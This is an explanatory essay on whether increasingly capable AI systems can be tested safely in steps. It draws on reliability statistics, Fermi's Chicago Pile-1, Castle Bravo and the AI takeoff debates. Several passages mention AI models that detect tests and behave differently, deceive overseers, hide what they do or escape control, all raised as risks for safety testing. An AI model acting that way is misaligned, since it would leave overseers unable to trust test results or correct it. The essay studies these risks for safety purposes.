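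Their simplest case has two quantities. The old system's failure rate is *p*, and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new system is no worse. If the new system is indeed no worse, it fails at most at rate *p*. If it is worse, nothing in the assessor's knowledge limits how much worse, so a cautious assessor has to allow for a system that fails every time. The highest expected failure rate is therefore

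*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1

Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 uses and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. If the assessor assumes that a worse system would fail every time, the new system's estimated chance of failure per use is about 0.101, or roughly one in ten. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% doubt. If the assessor were certain that the new system was no worse, the estimate would be 0.001, the same as for the old system.

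A few tests can rule out the possibility that a replacement fails every time, which nobody should expect anyway. Suppose the assessor in the same example is slightly less certain, and is only 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is below 0.001. After ten clean tests of the new system, the cautious estimate falls to about 0.005, and after 1,000 it is close to 0.001. Further testing hardly lowers it, because the assessor has no evidence that even the old system was better than that. If the assessor also believed there was a 50% chance that the old system had no faults, 10,000 clean tests of the new one would lower the estimate to 0.00004.

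Littlewood and colleagues also found that a seemingly cautious way to assess a new system is too optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start with the estimate for the old system and update it as the new one passes tests. But if the old system might have been terrible, the new one might be better and still be mediocre. A terrible system soon fails a test, while a mediocre one can pass hundreds, so clean results rule out less than the assessor thinks.

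In one of their examples, even complete certainty that the new system was no worse than the old one saved less than half the testing that a standard calculation would require. With 90% confidence of this, their cautious method required more than twice as much testing as the standard one. They chose the numbers for illustration and knew of no case where anyone had put a figure on this confidence, so the general pattern matters more than the exact amounts.

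The same mathematics applies when a system stays the same but its surroundings change. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused the inertial platform that had worked well on Ariane 4. Its engineers believed the new rocket would be no more demanding on the platform than the old one. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its flight in 1996. An AI model's surroundings can change in a similar way when a company gives it new tools or lets it work longer without supervision.

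### An illustration with a 1% doubt

Some invented numbers show what this means for a jump. Suppose an AI system has completed 10,000 trials without a serious failure, so the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.0003. The developer trains a new version and thinks there is a 99% chance that it is similar enough for the old bound to apply. There is a 1% chance that it is different in kind and fails 10% of the time. The combined rate is

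0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0013

This is more than four times the old bound, and most of it comes from the unlikely case. If the developer had run a million clean trials on the old version, a hundred times as many, the old bound would be 0.000003, but the combined rate would fall only to about 0.001. Further testing of the old version could not lower it below that.

| Chance that the new version is different in kind | Combined rate after 10,000 clean trials of the old version | Combined rate after 1,000,000 clean trials |
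|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0013 | 0.0010 |
| 10% | 0.0103 | 0.0100 |

A capability jump puts the developer in a lower row of the table. In the bottom row, a hundred times as much experience with the old version makes almost no difference.

Testing the new version is much more useful than testing the old one further. Suppose the new version passes 50 trials. A version that failed 10% of the time would have only about a 0.5% chance of doing so, so the chance that the new version is different in kind drops from 1% to about 0.005%. The combined rate returns to roughly 0.0003, a larger reduction than 990,000 extra trials of the old version would produce.

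The developer can test the new system directly, which is a good reason to doubt that a jump makes testing useless. But the 50 trials exposed the fault because it was common and occurred under test conditions. If the new version failed only once in 1,000 trials, it would pass all 50 about 95% of the time. If it failed only in situations that the tests left out, it would always pass. The developer also has to survive the first failure, whatever it is.

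### Will a test fall inside the warning window?

Suppose a dangerous fault becomes visible at one level of capability, and its harm becomes too great to undo at a higher level. The range between these levels is the warning window. A developer who tests a system in that window has a chance to learn from the fault, but one who jumps from below the window to above it won't see the fault until its harm is too great to undo.

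Suppose the window is *g* points wide on some capability scale and the developer tests a new system every *s* points. Nobody knows where the window begins, so assume it is equally likely to begin anywhere between two tests. If *s* is larger than *g*, the chance that a test lands in the window is *g*/*s*. Otherwise, at least one test always lands in it.

As a second example, suppose the window is 8 points wide and the tests are 25 points apart. A test falls inside the window only if the window begins within the 8 points before that test, so the chance is 8/25, or 32%. Testing every 12.5 points would double the chance to 64%, and testing every 8 points would guarantee a hit. Faster progress alone would not change these chances if the developer kept the same number of points between tests, but it would leave less time to act on a warning.

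A test in the window may still miss the fault. Let *d* be the chance that a test in the window reveals it. For steps wider than the window, the chance of a warning becomes *d* × *g*/*s*. If *d* is 50%, the developer in the example gets a warning only 16% of the time.

With smaller steps, several tests land in the window, and their combined chance of finding the fault depends on why a test might miss it. The misses may be independent, as when testers sample a few hundred tasks and the fault happens not to come up. Then *k* tests reveal the fault with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ, which rises quickly with *k*. But the tests may all miss the fault for the same reason, in which case running more of them doesn't help. For example, they may all leave out the same situation, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

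| Points between tests | Tests that land in an 8-point window | Chance of a warning if misses are independent | Chance of a warning if one cause decides every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 or 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 8 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 94% | 50% |
| 1 | 8 | 99.6% | 50% |

The last column assumes a 50% chance that such a cause exists. If it certainly exists, the chance of a warning is zero, however small the steps are. The Comet's makers were in this position. They had accidentally strengthened their cabin section before the fatigue test, so they could have kept testing it without learning how soon the cabins in service would crack.

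The model is crude. A real fault may become visible gradually, and developers can test more often where they expect trouble. The model also treats the window's width as fixed, although better ways to detect a fault early or undo its harm would widen it. But it separates two problems that need different remedies. A developer whose steps are too wide should take smaller ones, but if one cause hides the fault every time, the developer needs a different kind of test.

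Different kinds of test may still miss some of the same faults. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, in the hope that their errors would not coincide. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently. One reason was that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with nothing in common tend to fail on the same ones. Similarly, a fault that one kind of test misses is probably harder than average for other kinds to find.

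## When nuclear fission was discovered, could its effects be predicted?

Developers who can't learn much from tests of earlier systems could still build a new one safely if they could predict from theory how it would behave. Physicists were in roughly this position after the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus, and their predictions varied in accuracy. In 1942 they predicted almost exactly how large the first nuclear reactor would have to be to start, but in 1954 they underestimated the power of a bomb by more than half.

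### From "moonshine" to a memorandum

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Physicists could break up only a few nuclei at a time, and this took far more energy than it released. The same month, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a possible solution. If a neutron (an uncharged particle found in nuclei) could make a nucleus release two neutrons, those two could make other nuclei release four, and so on. He did not know of an element that would do this.

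Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium the following year without noticing. They were firing neutrons at it, expecting to make slightly heavier elements, and mistook the products for these. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), about five years passed before anyone realised what the group had done.

Late in 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom weighs little more than half as much as a uranium atom. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split and that the pieces weighed slightly less than the original. Using Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*², they calculated that the missing mass had become about 200 million electron volts of energy per atom. Burning releases a few electron volts per atom, so physicists knew almost at once that fission released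 tens of millions of times more energy per atom.

Physicists did not yet know whether fission could sustain a chain reaction, because they could not predict from theory how many neutrons each fission released. Fermi first called neutron emission a "remote possibility", by which he meant about 10%. Commenters debate that figure in *Well… there is the remote possibility that neutrons may be emitted*. By April 1939 two groups at Columbia University, one of them Fermi's, had published measurements showing that fission released extra neutrons and that a chain reaction might be possible.

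In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, described a bomb that would use uranium-235, the form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* predicted an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy the centre of a big city, and warned about the bomb's radiation. They calculated that one pound of uranium-235 would be enough, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges that figure far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound. Fifteen months after fission was discovered, and with no bomb to test, they had correctly described what a bomb would do but greatly underestimated how much material it needed. Their mistake made the weapon look easier to build than it was, which gave governments that believed them more reason to worry.

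### How Fermi approached the critical point

The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite blocks and lumps of uranium under the stands of a university stadium. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium-235.

Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If *k* is 0.9, 1,000 neutrons lead to 900, then 810, and the chain dies out. If *k* is exactly 1, the pile is critical and the reaction sustains itself, and if *k* is above 1, the reaction grows. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so adding layers raises *k*.

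Before building the full pile, the physicists built thirty smaller ones, which could not sustain a reaction, to measure the materials. While building the full pile, they had to avoid reaching the critical size by accident. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi 1952), a declassified wartime report, describes how they did this. Every night the crew left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this radioactivity. As the pile approached the critical size, the radioactivity would rise without limit and the ratio would fall to zero.

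| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no steady level | – |

The activity climbed faster and faster, nearly tripling between layers 51 and 54, but these readings alone didn't make it obvious where the climb would end. Over the same layers, the ratio fell by about 5 per layer, and at that rate it would reach zero at about layer 56. The crew stopped at layer 57. Well before then, they had inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and they removed the strips only once a day to take a reading. Any one strip could keep *k* below 1.

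The nightly readings were useful because the original plan was slightly wrong. The crew had meant to build a complete sphere, and had hung a balloon-cloth tent around the pile so that they could pump out the air if it did not become critical. It became critical before they had finished the sphere. Fermi concluded that the small experiments had underestimated the multiplication factor by about 0.003 or 0.004.

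On 2 December 1942 Fermi applied the same method to the last control rod. At 10:37 a.m. he had George Weil pull it out to the 13-foot mark and pointed to the spot on the chart where the neutron count would level off, which it did. Below *k* = 1 every chain dies out, but uranium atoms that split on their own keep starting new ones, so the count settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − *k*). Weil went on withdrawing the rod by six inches or a foot at a time, and Fermi predicted each result. Late in the morning an automatic safety rod interrupted the test because its trigger was set too low. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi asked for one more foot and said that the count would now keep climbing. It climbed for 28 minutes, and then he had the emergency rod put back.

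### Why the reaction grew slowly

With all the cadmium out, *k* was about 1.0006, so each generation had 0.06% more neutrons than the last. How quickly that adds up depends on how long a generation takes. If *l* is the average time between generations, the number of neutrons grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) every

*T* = *l*/(*k* − 1) seconds.

Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out at the instant of fission. About 0.65% are delayed because they come from fragments that take time to decay. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, gives measured half-lives of between 2.5 and 57 seconds for these fragments.

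A few late neutrons slow the average enormously. The American training handbook *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* gives an example in which a prompt generation takes 0.00005 seconds and a delayed one 12.5 seconds. The average is

0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.0813 seconds

With *k* at 1.0006, *T* is about 136 seconds, so the number of neutrons doubles about every minute and a half. Fermi measured a *T* of about two minutes.

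Without delayed neutrons, *l* in the same example would be 0.00005 seconds, and the neutron count would grow about 160,000-fold in one second. Neutrons live longer in graphite, so the count in Chicago Pile-1 would have grown more slowly. With a lifetime of a thousandth of a second, the figure that West Texas A&M University uses in a teaching example, the count would have doubled every 1.2 seconds. Fermi watched the counters for about a minute each time he calculated the rate of rise. That is long enough for about fifty doublings, so the pile would have destroyed itself before the minute was up.

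Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them to keep going. Once *k* passes about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can make the reaction grow on their own, and the reactor is "prompt critical". In an example from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the reaction in a reactor with *k* at 1.012 and no delayed neutrons grows almost 500 million-fold in a tenth of a second.

The pile's warning window was therefore the range from 1 to 1.0065, and Fermi used about a tenth of it. The earlier estimates were off by 0.003 or 0.004, about half the width of the window, so a crew that trusted them and skipped the nightly measurements could have had a serious accident. The window came from the way uranium's fragments happen to decay, not from anyone's design. If the fragments had all decayed instantly, Fermi would have understood the pile just as well but would have had almost no time to use that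 understanding.

A bomb has to work beyond the window, where prompt neutrons alone sustain the chain reaction. *Critical Assemblies* (2021) notes that physicists had too little enriched uranium to study such reactions until early 1945. Scientists developing the American bomb at Los Alamos then dropped a slug of uranium through a hole in a larger assembly, which made the whole prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second as the slug fell past.

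### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Edward Teller, a physicist on the bomb project, worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the world. Nobody could test this danger in steps. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, head of the project's theoretical division. They concluded that it would not happen, and the first bomb went off in the Trinity test in July 1945.

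Teller and two colleagues wrote up a full calculation in August 1946, probably along the same lines as the wartime one. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. They did not know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the nuclei fuse about as often as their size allows and that every fusion releases the most energy it plausibly could. Even with these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains. At the most extreme temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching those temperatures would take bombs far bigger than anyone was then considering.

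This was a good way to reason about a danger that nobody could safely test. The physicists didn't need to predict exactly how nitrogen would react, only to show that its reactions could not sustain themselves. Still, they ended by calling for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Teller had also told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test, when their conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. When a calculation shows that a disaster is impossible, the main remaining risk is that the calculation contains a mistake.

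### The bomb that was more than twice as strong as planned

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific. The test, Castle Bravo, used a new solid fuel containing two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion and assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

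By then American scientists had twelve years' experience of chain reactions and had set off a full-scale hydrogen device in 1952. That device contained no lithium, so they could not have discovered their mistake from it. This case is a clear example of premise 2, that experience carries over only to similar systems.

The Bravo designers also handled their ignorance differently from the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition. The physicists assumed the worst plausible value for an unknown reaction, while the designers assumed lithium-7 would contribute nothing. Both calculations relied on the same science, so a good theory isn't enough to guarantee a safe prediction, and someone also has to notice which parts are guesses.

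### X-rays and radium

X-rays and radium were discovered about four decades before fission, and people used both widely before anyone understood the harm they could do. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium three years later. The Curies gave friends vials of radium, which glowed in the dark. Marie Curie later died of a blood disease that her work may well have caused. In the 1910s and 1920s, workers who painted watch dials with radium paint shaped their brushes with their lips, and some developed fatal bone disease years later.

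They could not have learned of the danger from the physics of the time, which described the rays but explained almost nothing about living tissue. In *Better Never?*, a lecture against precautionary regulation, Kazman (2003) argued, much as Wildavsky did, that requiring full knowledge first would probably have kept this work on hold to this day. He had a point, given how many lives X-rays have saved, but the injuries, like those from car crashes, came one person at a time.

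When Fermi ran the Chicago pile at higher power on 12 December 1942, he stopped at about 200 watts to keep the radiation outside the building well below the "physiological tolerance dose". Doctors and physicists had learned to set such a limit from decades of radiation injuries, and Fermi could not have worked it out from the theory of fission.

### What would an AI developer need?

Fermi had three advantages that AI developers have only in part: a quantitative theory from which he knew what to measure, small piles in which neutrons obeyed the same laws as in the large one, and a way to measure how far he was from the critical point before he reached it.

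AI developers can forecast some quantities, such as pretraining loss, from smaller training runs (a later section covers how far such forecasts extend to capabilities and behaviour). But nobody has an equation for predicting from a model's loss whether it will deceive its overseers, whereas Fermi could calculate a pile's doubling time from *k*.

AI developers can easily run small experiments, and they run many, but the results may not show how larger systems will behave. A neutron behaves the same way in a knee-high nuclear pile as in one that fills a room, so physicists could use small piles to predict what would happen in large ones. Testing a model too weak to deceive anyone, however, may reveal nothing about what a stronger model will do once it can deceive people.

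The biggest gap is that AI developers lack measurable margins. If AI systems ever improved themselves in the kind of chain that Yudkowsky described in 2008, a developer would want to know the chain's multiplication factor. Developers have no equivalent of the foil left overnight in a nuclear pile to measure that factor, or to show how close a model is to being able to escape control. AI also has no conserved quantity like energy, so nobody can write a proof like the one for atmospheric ignition, showing that gains must always be smaller than losses.

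A lot also depends on whether a new principle of intelligence would explain why a system works. Meitner and Frisch explained why uranium had split before anyone could exploit it, and people could use the same explanation to see what to fear. A theory of intelligence might likewise help its discoverers predict what their system would do. A better training algorithm found by trial and error would be more like X-rays, which people used for years before anyone could say what the rays did to them. Much of modern AI has come from trial and error.

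### The nuclear comparison in the AI debate

In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares point out that Fermi's team built a reactor inside a major city with no containment building, using high school dropouts to stack the bricks. Nothing went wrong, they say, because Fermi understood what he was doing. A crew without his understanding might have seen many small piles settle down harmlessly and then built one that did not. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are like that crew, since nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model a chain reaction. They also argue that being unable to calculate the danger threshold is a reason to stop adding bricks, and that disagreement among experts about where it lies is no reason to relax.

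The comparison strongly supports the claim that a good record with small systems can be worthless without a theory of what changes as they grow. But Yudkowsky and Soares play down how much testing Fermi did. He used thirty trial piles, took nightly measurements and had a rod withdrawn a few inches at a time. Their account also understates his conventional precautions. Besides the automatic safety rods, he had one man ready to drop the emergency rod by cutting a rope with an axe, and three others waiting above the pile to pour a cadmium solution over it. Fermi knew from theory that there was a critical point, and he used the measurements to correct his slightly wrong estimates of where it was. So the story also supports incremental testing, provided that the testers know what to measure.

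They also exaggerate when they write that a reactor explodes if it goes 0.65% past the critical point. The IAEA explains that operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately make them prompt critical for short pulses. The pulses are safe because engineers who knew the danger designed the fuel to slow the reaction.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the comparison has limits. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, they list ten ways in which superintelligent AI would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons, which don't make plans, copy themselves or improve themselves. They also say it could be easier in some ways. People who really understood AI could choose much about how a system thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. AI might also help with the research, though they doubt this will matter much, because people have no good way to check its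 solutions to the hardest problems.

*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) objects that the book lists disasters that people played down but leaves out predicted disasters that never came, such as Malthus's population collapse and the Y2K computer bug. Shariatmadari adds that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but grants that a serial doom-monger can still be right. This is a fair reason to distrust any estimate of risk that rests on a few memorable cases. It doesn't refute the narrower point about the pile, that anyone approaching a dangerous threshold needs to know it is there.

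It is harder to say whether AI has such a threshold. The economist Robin Hanson's chapter title "Abstraction, Not Analogy", from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky over how suddenly AI might advance, is a useful warning here. A chain reaction has a critical point because of how neutrons multiply. Comparing AI to a pile of uranium assumes that AI progress multiplies in a similar way, which is the point in dispute. There is better evidence on the separate question of how often technologies jump in general.

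The physicists also had time. The first reactor came four years after the discovery of fission, and the first bomb two and a half years after that, largely because the materials were hard to get. Fermi thought that obtaining enough pure graphite and uranium had probably been the project's greatest difficulty. In those years physicists measured neutrons, built their thirty small piles and worked out what would happen in a large one. In Bengio's scenario the data and computers are already in place, so whoever found the better algorithm could run it at full scale the same week.

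## Could one new idea suddenly produce much more capable AI?

Bengio's scenario begins when someone finds a much better algorithm. Nobody can calculate the odds of discovering a new idea, but researchers have counted how often other technologies jumped ahead of their past trends, and have argued at length about whether intelligence is a special case.

### How often have other technologies jumped?

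AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measured the size of a leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a technology at 600 units has been improving by two units a year, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the development came 95 years early. The investigation looked for leaps of more than ten years and of more than 100 years. It called a leap robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from any plausible continuation.

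*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, explosives and chess programs. Twenty of the trends contained a leap equal to more than ten years of progress, and 15 contained one of more than 100 years. In 12 trends, a leap of more than 100 years was also robust. Ten events caused all of these robust leaps, and the paper describes them and suggests reasons for most.

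| Event | What leapt | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | One famous engineer thought it a good idea |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Electric signals replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | The first cable had worked for only about a month |
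| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | Germany wanted to frighten Paris and accepted poor accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Planes were already faster than ships but had lacked the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | A new theory of bridge design and a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | A new source of energy |
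| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | An unpowered missile must be very fast to travel that far |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | A new class of materials |

Some of these leaps needed no sudden advance in the underlying technology. Planes had been getting faster for years, but their speed could not affect the Atlantic record until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Grace thinks that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the leap in 1957. Nuclear weapons are the closest match to a principle of intelligence, because a discovery in basic science made them possible. Their gain in explosive energy per weight equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress.

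The researchers picked trends in which they expected to find leaps, so their figures are a loose upper bound for technology in general. But they studied some trends over short periods and may have missed leaps outside them. Grace also warned that much of the data was unreliable and that the method required many judgements. For example, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if their growth rate had been rising, an assumption that fits the data on warships better.

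Whether a technology counts as a leap also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a leap in explosive power per dollar. Leaps appeared in 13 of 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in only 2 of the 6 that came closer to measuring what the product was for.

On average, about 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were robust leaps of more than 100 years. The study found no leap of even ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest, though only two earlier years of results were available for comparison. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts therefore starts from a very low base rate, and is not convinced by any of the usual arguments that AI is an exception.

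These thresholds are far too high for judging whether AI can be tested in steps. Modern language models went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, so ten years of progress would be twice that much. A sudden jump equal to two or three years of progress could leave developers with a very unfamiliar system, and the study did not count jumps that small.

### The chimpanzee argument

People who expect intelligence to be an exception often point to human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and human brains are just three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans have built power stations and travelled to the Moon. If a modest biological change made that much difference, a modest change to an AI might too.

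In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued against looking for a single principle behind intelligence, which he described as the product of many principles and many specialised parts that depend on each other. He complained that AI researchers had "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain all of intelligence, and thought this might be part of the reason the field had delivered so much less than it promised.

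By 2021, when he debated the question with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky was drawing a different lesson from biology, that some small changes to a mind open up a huge range of abilities at once. Evolution had selected human ancestors for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, but the resulting brain could also design a nuclear plant. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain but less than 10% of humanity's impact.

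The two views conflict less than they seem to. In 2002 Yudkowsky pointed out that a person without a heart stops working entirely, rather than becoming slightly less efficient. By the same reasoning, adding the last missing part to a complicated AI might make it suddenly work, so a jump in capability doesn't have to come from a simple principle.

Christiano replied that chimpanzees are a poor guide because evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science. According to the summary of his argument in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, evolution favours whatever helps an animal in its present environment, so intelligence improves only when it happens to help. An ability that has not been selected for can appear to jump once selection begins to favour it. But AI developers try to make every version more useful, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

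*Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions both halves of this reply. Human success depends on passing skills from one generation to the next, and small improvements in copying accuracy make skills last much longer. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts an average of 1/(1 − *p*) attempts, counting the one that fails. The average is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. So culture might become much more useful quite abruptly, even if the brain improves steadily. A reader objected that skills differ in difficulty, so the number of skills a group can keep might still grow smoothly.

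The essay also gives only a 30% chance that AI researchers will keep finding every simple, powerful improvement. They may spend years looking in the wrong place while computers get faster, and then have a lot of unused computing power when they find the right idea.

The chimpanzee comparison can't establish which change mattered most. If it was brain size, the equivalent for AI is adding compute, which developers already do. If it was language, much of the human advantage belongs to groups rather than to individual brains, a possibility that AI Impacts also raises. The comparison supports the idea of a principle of intelligence only if the key change was in the brain's basic method, and even then it is a single case.

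### A brain in a box

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain works in order to make future AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and will never become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a different kind, similar to the one the human brain uses, that needs far less computing power and can learn almost anything.

His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as a roughly uniform learning algorithm, repeated about 100 million times, which starts out random and learns vision, language and science. The instructions for building a brain must fit in a fairly small genome, so he thinks the algorithm can't be very complicated. Nobody yet knows how brains work, so there must be at least one powerful learning method left to discover.

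Byrnes guesses that this method could train an AI to human level on something like one consumer gaming chip, with 1,000 times less compute than companies were using to train language models in 2022. Once the method did anything impressive, he expects that getting from there to superintelligence would take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research. That step might take two years at most, and it might happen within a single training run. For comparison, he cites a forecast called *AI 2027*, which allows millions of person-years for the same step.

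A sudden jump from a new method would leave very little to test. Early versions would be obscure and less useful than language models, so hardly anyone would use them, and developers might reach superintelligence while they were still exploring what the method could do. A group with a long lead and good secrecy could slow down to test in small steps, but Byrnes thinks the delay would realistically last months rather than years.

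He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch. Reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting well past it took little extra work. He thinks language models have developed differently because they imitate human writing, which gives them useful abilities early but then limits them to roughly what humans already know.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes the AlphaZero comparison, estimating that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much compute if developers chose the best design at each scale. A developer who tested after every tenfold increase would get one or two tests in that range. That is reassuring for a system that already fills a data centre, but if Byrnes is right about the gaming chip, one company could supply 300 times the compute almost immediately.

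Byrnes admits that very profitable ideas rarely go undiscovered for years and then suddenly unlock large new capabilities. His counterexamples include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

Other readers asked why the missing idea should be so much better than existing ones. One commented on *Foom & Doom 1* that several rivals to the transformer, the standard design for language models, roughly match it but don't clearly beat it, including RWKV and Mamba. This might be because neural networks are close to some general limit. Another reader replied that the rivals might share a weakness with the transformer that a really different method would avoid.

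The cortex is good evidence that better learning methods exist, because people learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. It is much weaker evidence that such a method would be easy to find, need little compute or quickly pass human level. Byrnes acknowledges that his compute estimate rests on his own opinions about what the brain is calculating. He also expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, comparable to programming software, but events since 2025 have counted against that.

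### Many parts, and weaker versions first

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, disputes the idea that one big discovery would suddenly make AI much more capable. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he describes the usual scenario, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big improvement in software design. Hanson thinks academic subjects make the world look as if it runs on a few simple ideas. Living things and industries improve through many small changes, and he expects intelligence to do the same. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that even an insect is clever mostly because it can do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

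In a passage quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson also puts the chance of one AI secretly outgrowing everyone else and turning against its owners at much less than one percent. His estimate is for several things happening together, including a large sudden advance, a technology that improves many abilities at once, long secrecy and owners who fail to notice that the AI's goals have changed. A jump alone is more likely than all of these together. The worry about testing depends only on the first two, because a company could announce its discovery to the world and still be unable to predict what the new system would do.

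Language models seem to count against Hanson's view. One fairly simple training method, predicting the next token, has produced models that can translate, program and do mathematics, without separate teams building a module for each. Hanson could reply that the many small parts are in the training data, which contain a vast amount of human knowledge. A better algorithm would then still need the data, but companies already have it.

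In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world. This argument doesn't require intelligence to be complicated. He expected world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be a huge acceleration. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

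Yudkowsky answered that a weaker version might come first and still be no help. There was an almost critical nuclear pile before the first critical one, but only an hour or so before. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as their successful aeroplane. He also thought an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would behave quite differently from one that could hide everything, because the first would expect people to catch it.

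Christiano's argument is stronger when a weaker version of a method is useful enough to sell, because companies then have strong reasons to release it, and its users find faults that nobody looked for. His argument is weaker if the method does nothing valuable until it is nearly finished, as Byrnes expects. Byrnes's critic thinks developers would get useful work from the method earlier by combining an early version with language models, or by running it inefficiently in a huge data centre. Someone would then have a system that could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. That seems likely if a large company makes the discovery, but a small group might not have the data centre.

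### Which ideas improved language models?

Hanson has said that examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his mind, according to an AI Impacts summary. At least one innovation in the history of AI algorithms may be such an example.

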